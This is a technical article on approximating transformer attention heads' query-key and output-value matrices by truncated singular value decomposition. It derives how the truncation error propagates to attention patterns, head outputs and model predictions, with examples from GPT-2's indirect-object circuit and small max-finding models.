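# Low-rank approximation of attention circuits and the error it introduces into mechanistic explanations

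## Attention heads, their two weight matrices and the singular value decomposition

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and scores every token that might come next. Its attention layers, which move information from one token's position to another, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform the information at each position separately. Each attention layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that interpretability researchers still use for many experiments, has twelve layers with twelve heads each.

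Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer what a neural network does from its weights and internal activations. Attention heads are a good place to start, because two matrices describe most of what a head does. The query-key (QK) matrix determines which tokens the head takes information from, and the output-value (OV) matrix determines what it passes on. In GPT-2 small, each of these matrices has 589,824 entries, far too many to read. Researchers therefore often use singular value decomposition (SVD) to split the matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices, keep the few largest, and explain the head from this low-rank approximation. The approximation discards the smaller terms, so the explanation depends on the assumption that the largest terms are the ones the model uses.

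### One head, step by step

For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector of length d_model, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Each layer reads from the stream with a linear map and adds its result back in, while the stream itself does no processing. A layer's output stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

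In GPT-2 small, d_model is 768 and the vectors inside a head have length 64 (Franco and Crovella, 2024, *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*). The following description of what a head does leaves out biases and normalisation for now.

1. It multiplies each token's residual-stream vector by three 64 × 768 matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. The results are that token's query, key and value.
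2. For token i it takes the dot product of i's query with the key of every token j up to and including i. Each dot product is an attention score.
3. It divides the scores by 8 (the square root of 64) and applies softmax, which exponentiates them and rescales them to sum to one. The resulting weights A_ij are the attention pattern.
4. It adds up the values of the tokens, each weighted by A_ij.
5. It multiplies the sum by a 768 × 64 matrix, W_O, and adds the result to token i's residual stream.

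Elhage and colleagues rewrite these steps so that queries, keys and values drop out. Let x be the vector of the token that is looking and y the vector of a token it might look at. The score is (W_Q x)^T (W_K y), which equals

x^T W_QK y, with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K.

The value and output steps also collapse into one, since both are linear. What the head adds to token i is

Σ_j A_ij W_OV x_j, with W_OV = W_O W_V.

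(Many papers store the weights the other way round and write the same matrix as W_Q W_K^T.) Nobody runs a model like this, because multiplying by the full products would be very slow. The products are used for analysis, mainly because they separate where a head attends from what it moves. If one records the attention patterns from a run and holds them fixed, the output of a model with only attention layers is a linear function of the input tokens, ignoring normalisation. So it makes sense to study W_OV without W_QK, except when asking how a change in the pattern alters the output.

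Both products are 768 × 768, but each passes through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so neither can have rank above 64. At least 704 of the 768 singular values are therefore exactly zero before any approximation. When a study reports that a head "is low-rank", the meaningful comparison is with 64. Keeping the 64 largest singular values introduces no error, but whether 5 are enough is an empirical question.

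Elhage and colleagues also show why a summary of a head's weights would be useful. Multiplying W_OV by the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the unembedding matrix, which turns vectors into token scores, shows what a head does in terms of actual tokens. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the expanded matrix has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues found interesting large entries but no clearly right way to summarise the whole matrix, and hoped that some matrix decomposition would provide one. They did use eigenvalues to detect heads that copy. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix maps to a multiple of itself, so positive eigenvalues suggest that attending to a token raises that same token's score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads. Eigenvectors suit that purpose, but they need not be orthogonal, and they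 poorly describe a head that maps one kind of information to another, because they are directions that map to themselves. The SVD lets input and output directions differ.

### The decomposition and what truncation guarantees

The SVD writes any real matrix M as a sum of rank-one terms,

M = σ_1 u_1 v_1^T + σ_2 u_2 v_2^T + …, with σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ … ≥ 0.

The u_i are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the v_i. Each pair (u_i, v_i) is a singular direction, and σ_i is its singular value. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* describes the decomposition as projecting a vector onto the input directions v_i, then using the results as coefficients for the output directions u_i. With W_OV, the head measures how much of each v_i is present in the token it attends to, multiplies that amount by σ_i and writes that much of u_i.

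For W_QK both sides are inputs, and the score splits into

x^T W_QK y = Σ_i σ_i (u_i · x)(v_i · y).

Each pair of singular vectors u_i and v_i contributes one term to the attention score. The term is positive when the query token's component along u_i and the key token's component along v_i have the same sign, and negative when the signs differ. The sum of all 64 terms is the exact score. The signs of the vectors are arbitrary, since flipping u_i and v_i together changes nothing. If two singular values are equal, their pairs of singular vectors can be rotated into each other without changing the sum. If the values are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the vectors substantially, so a label attached to one of them may no longer apply.

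A rank-k truncation M_k keeps the k terms with the largest singular values and drops the rest. The Eckart–Young theorem states that no other matrix of rank k or less comes closer to M in the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The remaining distance is

‖M − M_k‖_F = √(σ_{k+1}² + σ_{k+2}² + …).

The same truncation also minimizes the error in the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. The error in that norm is σ_{k+1}.

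The truncated SVD is the closest matrix of its rank in Frobenius norm, but this guarantee doesn't account for which inputs the matrix receives. The error in a particular score is the sum of σ_i (u_i · x)(v_i · y) over the dropped terms, so the two dot products matter as much as the singular value. In an invented example, a head has σ_1 = 10 and σ_2 = 1, and the rank-one truncation keeps 99% of the squared Frobenius norm. If the tokens in some sentence have components of 0.1 along u_1 and v_1 but 3 along u_2 and v_2, the full score is 10 × 0.01 + 1 × 9 = 9.1. The truncated matrix gives 0.1, which loses about 99% of the score.

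The theorem applies to scores in one setting. If x and y were independent random vectors with mean zero, uncorrelated coordinates and equal variance in every direction, the average squared error of the score would be proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of the dropped part, so truncation would minimise that average error for a given rank. Residual-stream vectors don't meet these conditions, since Elhage and colleagues found that in models with a large d_model the token embeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the available dimensions. The Frobenius norm is therefore the wrong measure of the effect on behaviour unless someone shows otherwise for the head in question. Measures that account for the actual inputs, the softmax and the later layers can rank the same truncations differently.

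The SVD returns perpendicular directions by definition, so their orthogonality may not reflect how the model represents features. If the model represents two related features by directions 60 degrees apart, no pair of singular directions on the same side (left or right) can match both.

### Why the product and not the factors

It might seem simpler to decompose W_Q and W_K separately, since those are the matrices the model stores. The trouble is that they are not uniquely determined by what the head does. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix R, replace W_Q by R W_Q and replace W_K by its inverse transpose times W_K, that is R^{-T} W_K. Then

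(R W_Q)^T (R^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T R^T R^{-T} W_K = W_Q^T W_K,

and every score is what it was. The singular values of the factors, however, can become almost anything. One can choose R so that the new W_Q has 64 singular values all equal to 1, in which case W_Q looks as though all its directions matter equally and W_K carries all the variation in size. The OV side has the same freedom, with W_O R and R^{-1} W_V in place of W_O and W_V. Only the products are fixed, so only their singular values describe the head rather than an accident of training.

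This also matters outside interpretability, in compression. Lesens, Rakhshan and Rabusseau (2025), in *KQ-SVD*, object to methods that apply a low-rank decomposition to the keys alone, because attention depends on inner products between queries and keys. A direction that accounts for much of the keys' size contributes nothing to these inner products if no query has a component along it.

Decomposing the product does not require building it. First find an orthonormal basis for each thin factor (a QR decomposition does this), so that W_Q^T = Q_1 R_1 and W_K^T = Q_2 R_2, where Q_1 and Q_2 are 768 × 64 with orthonormal columns and R_1 and R_2 are 64 × 64. Then

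W_QK = Q_1 (R_1 R_2^T) Q_2^T.

The matrix in brackets is only 64 × 64. If its SVD is A Σ B^T, the singular values of W_QK are the entries of Σ, and its singular directions are the columns of Q_1 A and Q_2 B. The number of operations grows roughly with 768 × 64² instead of 768³, a reduction of about 144 times, ignoring constant factors. For this reason, the *FactoredMatrix* class in TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability library, keeps a product in factored form and computes its norm, eigenvalues and SVD from the factors.

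The products AB and BA have the same trace and nonzero eigenvalues, so these can be computed from whichever product is the smaller matrix. The singular values of AB and BA generally differ, so the same shortcut doesn't work for them. Elhage and colleagues later found that their library had swapped the order when computing the Frobenius norm, which depends on singular values. The bug affected one diagram of how strongly heads in a two-layer model build on one another's output, and the corrected version showed more of this composition than the original.

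### What real models add

**Biases.** GPT-2 adds a constant vector to each query and key, so the score is (W_Q x + b_Q)^T (W_K y + b_K), which is no longer of the form x^T W_QK y. The usual repair appends a coordinate that always equals 1 to every token vector. Franco and Crovella write the score as [x; 1]^T Ω [y; 1], where Ω is the 769 × 769 matrix

Ω = [ W_Q^T W_K , W_Q^T b_K ; b_Q^T W_K , b_Q^T b_K ]

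The query and key biases can be included by appending each as an extra row to its weight matrix, and the resulting QK matrix still has rank at most 64. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) includes the biases in both the QK and OV matrices. The value bias is easy to handle because the attention weights sum to one, so it contributes the same vector, W_O b_V, wherever the head attends.

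The algebra is exact, but the SVD of Ω is not the SVD of W_QK. Two of the four blocks, W_Q^T b_K and b_Q^T b_K, do not involve y. They add the same amount to the score of every token that x might attend to, and softmax cancels anything added equally to all scores. They still count towards the size of Ω, so a large singular direction of Ω could in principle have no effect on where the head attends. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra coordinate and leaves W_QK unchanged by adding a constant vector to the tokens, W_Q^+ b_Q on the query side and W_K^+ b_K on the key side, where ^+ marks the pseudoinverse.

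**Rotary position embeddings.** Many newer models, among them Pythia and Gemma-2, encode position by rotating each query and key through angles that depend on where the token stands. With R_i and R_j for the rotations at positions i and j, the score becomes

x^T W_Q^T R_i^T R_j W_K y.

The combined rotation depends only on the distance between the tokens, but the QK matrix still differs for every distance. The plain W_QK applies at distance zero, when a token attends to itself. Franco and colleagues needed a single SVD per head for their method of tracing circuits on individual prompts, so they move the rotations from the matrix to the token vectors. They replace x with M_i x, where M_i = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q, and transform y in the same way using W_K. Since W_Q W_Q^+ is the identity whenever W_Q has full rank, W_Q M_i x equals R_i W_Q x, and the fixed matrix W_QK gives the original score.

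They checked the assumption on GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The condition numbers of W_Q and W_K (largest singular value over smallest) were below 1000 in every head and usually much lower, so the inversion is numerically safe. However, it makes singular directions harder to interpret. M_i is generally not a rotation of the residual stream and can lengthen some vectors considerably, so the vector projected onto u_i is a position-dependent version of the token that differs from the one the rest of the model uses. The dependence on position is no simpler than when it was in the matrix. These models also allow less freedom in choosing factors, because R cancels only if it commutes with the rotations.

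Before each attention layer, the model applies layer normalisation to every residual-stream vector. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Elhage and colleagues observe that everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring weights, because subtracting the mean is a fixed linear map that removes one dimension, and the gains and biases are also fixed. The division remains as a scalar that varies from token to token, making some tokens' scores larger or smaller without changing the directions involved.

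Folding in the gains changes the singular directions because it stretches 768 coordinates by 768 different factors. The singular values of the folded W_QK can come out in a different order, with different vectors attached. Two studies that both truncate "the QK matrix" of the same head at k = 5 may therefore keep different things if only one of them folded. More generally, the singular values depend on the units used for the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotation also preserves the singular values. But in a model without normalisation, doubling everything that layers write along some direction and halving the weights that read from it would change the singular values of W_QK without changing the model's behaviour. Normalisation rules out most such rescalings because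 it measures a vector's size in particular coordinates, which is a reason to use the folded matrix. Using it is still a choice, though, and that choice affects which components count as the largest.

In GPT-2 every head has its own W_K, but some later designs save memory by having a group of heads share one W_K while keeping separate query matrices. Each head still has a well-defined W_QK, but the key-side singular directions of all heads in the group lie in the same space, whose dimension is the head size (64, for example). The architecture itself therefore makes these directions overlap, so overlap is weaker evidence that the heads share a function. Multihead latent attention imposes a looser version of the same constraint. *Output Latent Spaces in Multihead Attention* (McCormick, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 project token vectors of length 7,168 down to 512 numbers for keys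 and values and 1,536 for queries. Truncating one head's W_QK in such models also introduces a problem that does not arise in GPT-2. The other heads can still use the dropped key directions, so the truncated head describes a computation that could not be produced by editing the shared keys alone.

### The indirect object task

Several of the experiments on singular directions use the same test case, indirect object identification (IOI). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Duplicate-token heads are active at the second "John", attend back to the first and output its position. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) are active at the last word, attend to the second "John" and pass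 the signal into the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads then attend to the names in the sentence, but less to "John" because of this signal, and so mostly copy "Mary". The inhibition signal acts through the name movers' QK matrices, and their OV matrices do the copying. Wang and colleagues tested the copying directly on the weights by passing the vectors of name tokens through W_OV and the unembedding. For all three name movers, the input name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

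The usual measure of success is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean difference of 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher in 99.3% of them. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy is only about 80%. The most likely reason for the gap is a difference in scoring, since it is easier for the correct name to outscore one other name than every other token in the vocabulary.

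IOI is a convenient benchmark, but its circuit is not fully understood. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying. The circuit alone reproduces 87% of the full model's logit difference, but a worst-case search found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model up to 3.09 apart. If removing singular directions from a name mover changes little, those directions may not matter, or the backup heads may have compensated for the loss. Wang and colleagues also did not check whether the duplicate-token heads' W_QK, applied to token embeddings, gives high scores to pairs of identical tokens.

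## How a truncation error reaches the attention pattern and the output

Dropping singular directions from a head's QK matrix changes its attention scores. Softmax turns the changed scores into a different attention pattern, the head writes a different vector to the residual stream, and the model may predict a different token. Researchers measure the error at each of these stages, and it can be small at one stage and large at the next, or the reverse. A reader therefore can't tell from a figure such as "99% of the matrix kept" how much the output changes without also knowing how each stage changes the error.

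### Where to measure the error

Truncation error in the weights is usually reported as the spectral error σ_{k+1}, the Frobenius error or the share of squared singular values kept. These measures take little compute because they need no text, but they don't account for the inputs the head receives. Weight-based measures can also give very different counts of a head's directions. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose heads have size 128, *SAKI-RoPE* (Zhang, 2026) reports a median stable rank, which is the squared Frobenius norm divided by σ_1², of 27.7. Keeping 99% of the spectrum's energy (usually the sum of squared singular values) took 106 directions.

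Score errors depend on the inputs, so one can summarize them by averaging the squared error over many pairs of tokens or by taking the largest error. Both measures include pairs that get almost no attention and give them no less weight than the others. They also count it as an error when all of a query token's scores rise by the same amount, although this leaves the attention pattern unchanged.

Two common measures compare the patterns themselves. If p and p̂ are the original and approximate attention weights, their total variation is

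TV = ½ Σ_j |p_j − p̂_j|,

which is the share of attention that has moved to other tokens. (Some texts leave out the ½.) The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences of p and p̂ from their midpoint. In bits it runs from 0 to 1, and it stays finite even if one pattern gives a token no weight at all. Neither measure takes account of what the head copies. Moving attention between two tokens that W_OV maps to the same vector has no effect on the output, while a small movement towards a token with a very different vector might.

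"Low-rank attention" can also refer to a low-rank approximation of the N × N matrix of attention weights between the N tokens of a text. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that approximate this matrix, mainly to save computation. A low-rank W_QK doesn't imply a low-rank attention pattern, because softmax exponentiates each score separately, which can raise the rank. For example, if the score of tokens i and j is the product a_i b_j, the score matrix has rank one, but its elementwise exponential has full rank when the a's are distinct and the b's are distinct.

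The natural measure of error in the head's output is the length of the difference between the original and approximate vectors. This measure weights all directions of the residual stream equally, though later layers may depend on only some of them.

Finally, the truncation error can change the model's behaviour. The KL divergence, Σ_t P_t log(P_t/P̂_t), compares the original model's whole next-token distribution P with the truncated model's P̂. The logit difference covers only two tokens, so it can stay the same while both lose probability to a third. Accuracy changes only when a different token becomes the most likely.

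Some behavioural measures compare the truncated model with the data, others compare it with the original model, and the two kinds can disagree. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformers for Time Series*, truncated the attention matrices of Chronos, a transformer that forecasts numerical series by converting numbers to tokens. At 57% of the matrices' original size, one measure of forecasting error on unseen datasets was 5.5% lower than the original model's. At 24%, the forecasting errors were still within about 5% of the original, but the overlap between the two models' ten most likely tokens (shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list) was 0.88. The truncated model forecast about as well as the original but made slightly different predictions, and faithfulness depends on whether the predictions match. Even identical predictions would not prove that the truncated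 head still works the same way, because other heads can compensate, as the backup name movers do in the IOI circuit.

### From singular values to scores

Let D = W_QK − M_k be the part that a rank-k truncation drops. For a query-side vector x and a key-side vector y, the error in the scaled score is x^T D y / √d_head. The spectral norm of D is σ_{k+1}, so the error is never larger in size than

ε = σ_{k+1} ‖x‖ ‖y‖ / √d_head.

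With several keys, ‖y‖ is the length of the longest key-side vector. The error reaches ε only if x points along u_{k+1} and y along v_{k+1}, unless other dropped directions have the same singular value.

For GPT-2 small, a rough calculation puts this worst case at 768 times the typical size of the first dropped term for random inputs. If we fold the normalisation gains into the weights and ignore biases, every normalised vector has length √768, or about 27.7, so ε = 768 σ_{k+1} / 8 = 96 σ_{k+1}. If x and y pointed in random directions, their components along any one singular vector would typically be about 1, and the first dropped term would contribute only about σ_{k+1}/8. Real inputs are neither random nor perfectly aligned with the dropped directions, and we can't determine from the singular values where they lie between these two cases.

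### From scores to the attention pattern

Write e_j for the error in the score of token j. The new attention weights are

p̂_j = p_j exp(e_j) / Σ_l p_l exp(e_l).

The numerator multiplies p_j by a factor between e^{−ε} and e^{ε}. The denominator is a weighted average of such factors, so it lies in the same range. Each attention weight therefore changes by a factor between e^{−2ε} and e^{2ε}. An error shared by all scores cancels, so the change is limited by the spread Δ, the largest e_j minus the smallest, which is at most 2ε.

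The spread also limits the total variation. Let S be the set of tokens that gain attention. The truncation multiplies the odds of S (its share of the attention divided by the rest) by at most e^Δ. A given change in log-odds moves the most probability when it is centred on even odds, running from −Δ/2 to Δ/2. That change moves tanh(Δ/4) of the attention, and so

TV ≤ tanh(Δ/4) ≤ tanh(ε/2).

This inequality is known for probability distributions in general. *Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) proves it with an extra factor of 2, because it defines total variation without the ½. *Spatial Mixing and Deterministic Approximate Counting of Multi-spin Systems* (2026) gives the version used here. Both state it in terms of the Hilbert distance, which equals Δ for two attention patterns.

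For small errors the bound is close to ε/2, so at ε = 0.1 no more than about 5% of the attention can move. In the GPT-2 calculation above, keeping ε to 0.1 requires σ_{k+1} to be about 0.001 or less. At ε = 3 the bound is 0.91, which allows almost all of the attention to move.

Another bound uses the combined size of all the score errors. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that, in any ℓ_p norm, the attention weights change by at most half as much as the scores. In the Euclidean norm, this bounds the change in the attention pattern in terms of the mean squared score error, but for a given mean squared error the bound gets looser as texts get longer. With 1,000 keys and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the bound is 1.58, which is uninformative because any two attention patterns are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart.

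Sometimes only the ranking matters, for instance when a system uses approximate scores to pick the k most attended tokens. Zhang points out that the truncated scores pick the right tokens whenever 2ε is smaller than the gap between the kth and (k+1)th highest scores, because truncation lowers the higher score by at most ε and raises the lower one by at most ε. The same truncation may therefore preserve the top k tokens in a sentence where their scores are well above the rest, but change them in one where many tokens have similar scores.

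### A two-key example

Suppose W_QK has only two singular values, 10 and 1, and the scores need no further scaling. In the singular bases, the query is (1, 2) and the two keys are A = (1, 1) and B = (1, −1). A's score is 10·1·1 + 1·2·1 = 12, and B's is 10·1·1 − 1·2·1 = 8. This gap of 4 gives A 98% of the attention.

There are two ways to keep one singular direction:

| | Keep the larger direction | Keep the smaller direction |
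|---|---|---|
| Share of squared singular values kept | 99% | 1% |
| Scores of A and B | 10 and 10 | 2 and −2 |
| Size of the error in each score | 2 | 10 |
| Attention on A | 50% | 98% |
| Total variation | 0.48 | 0 |

The standard rank-one truncation keeps the larger singular direction and splits attention evenly between A and B. That direction adds 10 to both scores, which softmax cancels, so the smaller direction alone determines how the head divides its attention between them. Explaining this head by its top singular direction would therefore describe a real part of the scores without explaining where the head attends. Score error is also misleading here, because keeping only the smaller direction preserves the attention pattern but produces score errors five times larger than the standard truncation does.

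The total variation here is 0.48, so all the bounds hold, but loosely. The lengths of the vectors give ε = √10, or about 3.2, which limits the total variation to 0.92. The actual score errors, −2 for A and +2 for B, lower that limit to 0.76.

The example doesn't show how common such heads are. A direction that adds the same amount to every key's score in one sentence may add different amounts in another. But the example does show that the attention pattern can't, in general, be inferred from the share of squared singular values.

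### From the pattern to the head's output

A head's output changes for two reasons if one truncates both of its matrices: it attends to different tokens, and it copies different things from them. Write Ŵ_OV for the truncated OV matrix and y_j for the vector of token j. The difference between the original and the truncated output splits into

Σ_j p̂_j (W_OV − Ŵ_OV) y_j + Σ_j (p_j − p̂_j) W_OV y_j.

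Let R be the length of the longest y_j. The first sum is an average of vectors no longer than σ_{k+1}(OV)·R. In the second, the absolute differences in attention add up to 2·TV, and each multiplies a vector no longer than σ_1(OV)·R. The output error is therefore at most

R (σ_{k+1}(OV) + 2·TV·σ_1(OV)).

The second term contains the largest singular value of the OV matrix, not a dropped one, so keeping W_OV exact does not correct the error that arises when attention moves to the wrong token.

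This bound assumes that the head takes attention from one vector and gives it to an equally long one pointing the opposite way. If one cares about a single number, such as the head's contribution to a logit, there is a tighter version. Let h_j be the contribution that token j would make if it had all the attention. The change in pattern then alters the total by at most

TV × (max h_j − min h_j).

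*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) used this bound on six first-layer heads of GPT-2 small. The error there comes from splitting each key into a part that depends on the token and a part that depends on its position, which layer normalisation mixes, rather than from truncating an SVD. Across 100 random web texts, the total variation between the true and approximate attention patterns was typically about 0.05, so the approximation moved about 5% of the attention.

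Whether 5% is small depends on the range of the h_j. Gibson argued that it was small enough for his purpose because the neurons he studied add up contributions from many tokens. He also chose heads that spread their attention widely and depend only weakly on content. A name mover does roughly the opposite. If one name would contribute 20 to a logit with full attention and all other tokens would contribute nothing, moving 5% of the attention away from that name lowers the logit by 1. The 0.05 figure is a useful example of a measured pattern error, but it is not a threshold for other heads.

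Truncating the OV matrix can cause the same problem as truncating the QK matrix. Suppose the OV matrix's singular values are also 10 and 1, and the head gives all its attention to a token with components of 1 along both input directions. The full head writes 10u_1 + u_2, while a rank-one truncation writes 10u_1, an error of only about 10% of the output's length. If the difference between the unembedding vectors for "Mary" and "John" is 3u_2, then, ignoring the final normalisation, the full head adds 3 to the logit difference and the truncated head adds nothing. The u_1 component has no direct effect on the choice between the two names, though it might still matter because a later layer could read it.

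The algebra is much less informative beyond the head itself, because later layers can amplify the error or cancel it. If several heads are truncated at once, the later ones also receive altered inputs. A formal proof may have to multiply worst-case bounds, but the resulting guarantees weaken quickly as the errors compound.

### Weighting the error by the data

Plain truncation minimises the error in the weights. To preserve scores, one can instead minimise the score error on vectors from real text. This requires the second moments of the query-side vectors x and the key-side vectors y, C_q = E[x x^T] and C_k = E[y y^T]. C_q measures how large the query-side vectors are along each direction. Their average squared component along a unit vector a is a^T C_q a.

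Let Ŵ be any low-rank replacement for W = W_QK, and let D = W − Ŵ. The squared score error, leaving out the constant factor of d_head, is

(x^T D y)² = x^T D y y^T D^T x.

Average over y first. If the distribution of y doesn't depend on x, this replaces y y^T with C_k. Averaging over x then gives

E[(x^T D y)²] = tr(C_q D C_k D^T) = ‖C_q^{1/2} (W − Ŵ) C_k^{1/2}‖_F².

The best Ŵ follows from the Eckart–Young theorem. Form G = C_q^{1/2} W C_k^{1/2}, truncate its SVD to the k largest terms to get G_k, and undo the weighting:

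Ŵ = C_q^{−1/2} G_k C_k^{−1/2}.

This works because multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change a matrix's rank, so choosing the best rank-k Ŵ is the same as choosing the best rank-k approximation to G. The remaining error is the sum of the squared singular values dropped from G. If the second-moment matrices are not invertible, pseudoinverses replace the inverses. Plain truncation is the special case in which the inputs have the same second moment in every direction.

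The weighting can change the order of the directions. A direction with a large singular value moves down if queries or keys rarely have a large component along it, and one with a modest singular value moves up if they often do. The order also depends on the text, so the top directions of G on computer code may differ from those on novels. Data-weighted truncation is now a standard idea in compression.

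The independence assumption is doubtful because a query and its keys come from the same text, so they share a topic and often a style. A token can also attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and in models with rotary embeddings the score depends on the distance between the two tokens. The assumption is especially doubtful for duplicate-token heads, which respond when the query token and the key token match, because matches are rare among randomly paired tokens. *A3* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same formula without mentioning independence, by minimising the total squared score error over every pairing of a query with a key in a sample of text. The algebra is then exact, but the assumption is now built into the choice of pairings, most of which the model would never make.

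Zhang tested the independence assumption on all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-3.1-8B. For each head, he predicted how much of the mean squared score a rank-32 approximation would preserve, then measured it on real query–key pairs in their proper order. The predictions and measurements correlated at 0.997, with a median gap of 0.0009. This is good evidence that assuming independence does little harm to the average score error on ordinary text. It is weaker evidence about rare pairs, which barely affect an average, and Zhang made the comparison before applying the rotary embeddings. When he included the rotations, the relative error of the same method rose from 0.0008 for keys fewer than 16 tokens away to 0.0050 for keys more than 16,000 tokens away. Averaging C_q over the rotations kept the error between 0.0009 and 0.0013 at all distances.

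Rare keys caused a much more serious failure. Many heads give a lot of attention to the first token of a text, known as an attention sink. Zhang used rank-32 scores to select 128 keys per query in a text of 32,000 tokens, then ran exact attention on the selected keys. Estimating the second moments from the whole text instead of its first 512 tokens raised the median share of correctly selected keys from 0.71 to 0.79. But when the first token belonged among the 128, the method kept it only 34% of the time, down from 87%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 14.2 with 512 calibration tokens to 79.7 with 16,384. The sink is one unusual vector among thousands, so a larger sample dilutes its influence on C_k. Always including the first four tokens removed the failure.

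Score error also counts shifts that softmax ignores, namely those that change all of a query's scores by the same amount. In the two-key example, dropping the smaller singular term gives a mean squared score error of 4 and dropping the larger gives 100, so the larger term looks more important even when the error is measured on the right data. Subtracting the average key, (1, 0), from both keys before computing the error fixes this. The centred keys are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and dropping the larger term now gives zero error. (With only one query, another rank-one matrix could reproduce both scores exactly, but it would not be one of the two singular terms.) Zhang also centres the keys, but stores the average's contribution separately to recover the full scores. An explanation of an attention pattern can leave that contribution out, provided the average is taken over the keys included in that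 query's softmax.

Computing the weighting separately for each prompt avoids averaging over texts. *AttSVD* (2026) weights the stored keys by the prompt's queries and the stored values by how much attention each token receives. The resulting directions fit that prompt but may not describe the head on others.

For the OV matrix, Wong and colleagues weight only the input side. W_OV acts on the attention-weighted averages z_i = Σ_j A_ij y_j, whose second moment is C_z. The best rank-k replacement is [W_OV C_z^{1/2}]_k C_z^{−1/2}, where the brackets denote truncation to rank k. This minimises the average squared length of the output error, which weights every output direction equally, so it would not preserve the small direction that separates "Mary" from "John".

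To go from single heads to the whole layer, Wong and colleagues bound the squared error of the summed outputs by the sum of the heads' squared errors. This bound does not hold in general. If two heads have the same error a, the squared error of their sum is 4‖a‖², while their separate squared errors add up to 2‖a‖². Multiplying the sum of squared errors by the number of heads gives a valid bound. The solution for each head is unaffected, but small errors in every head can add up to more than the published bound.

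### A theorem for low-rank inputs

If the inputs occupy only a few directions, a head needs to be accurate only on those. Yu and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about a whole attention layer, including its softmax. They collect all the embedded vectors that can occur in an input as the columns of a matrix Ξ, and assume that

- no column is longer than a constant C;
- the spectral norms of W_Q^T W_K and W_V are at most C√d, where d is the width of the model;
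- for the chosen rank r < d, the singular value σ_{r+1}(Ξ) is at most 1.

Then there are query, key and value matrices of rank r whose attention output differs from the original by at most O(√d · σ_{r+1}(Ξ)) in the Frobenius norm. The same matrices work for every sequence built from the columns of Ξ. The hidden constant depends only on C, but the theorem gives no value for it, so the theorem cannot provide a numerical error bound for a particular model.

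The singular value in this bound is that of the inputs, not the weights. The theorem guarantees only that suitable low-rank matrices exist. It does not show that truncating the SVD of the trained matrices produces them, or that training makes the weights low-rank. It therefore supports low-rank approximation in general more than it supports interpreting a head from its top singular directions.

Its main condition suits time series better than language. Nearby numbers can have nearby embeddings, and Yu and colleagues found that the singular values of time-series embeddings fall much faster than those of the language model T5's embeddings of *A Tale of Two Cities*. They also proved a lower bound on the error. For any chosen set of input singular values no larger than 1, they construct an input, together with query and key matrices, for which replacing an orthogonal value matrix with any rank-r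 matrix causes an error of at least σ_{r+1}/4. Because these are special constructions, they don't prove that truncation causes large errors in a trained language model, but the experiments suggest that it harms a language model more than a forecasting model. When the attention matrices were reduced to 57% of their original size, the forecasting model Chronos was about as accurate as before, while T5's log-perplexity was 29% higher.

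Even for time series, the theorem covers only one layer at a time, and the inputs to deeper layers are less close to low-rank. Yu and colleagues show that in a layer with h heads, the kth singular value of the output can be roughly as large as the (k/h)th singular value of the input. In Chronos, the numerical rank of the query matrices (the number of singular values above a fixed fraction of the largest) also increases in later layers. A rank that is sufficient for heads in early layers may therefore be too low for heads in later ones.

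## A formal proof built on a rank-one summary

The bounds in the previous section are loose because they apply to any head, and they don't extend past the head's output. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used a low-rank summary to prove a guarantee about a whole model's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers and found that each model's attention scores are almost exactly rank one. The models answer 99.92% of inputs correctly. Proofs that used the low-rank summary guaranteed an accuracy of 67.5% or 28.4%, depending on how the proof bounded the effect of the part left out.

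### How the models find the largest number

Each model has one attention layer with a single head, and no MLP layers, biases or normalisation. The input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and both the residual stream and the head's internal vectors have length 32. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, few enough to run them all and measure the true accuracy.

The model has only one layer, so the head reads only token and position embeddings. Multiplying W_QK by the embeddings on both sides gives a 64 × 64 table with a score for each pair of query and key tokens. The table uses the average position embedding on the key side. Removing the remaining effect of position raised the mean accuracy only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

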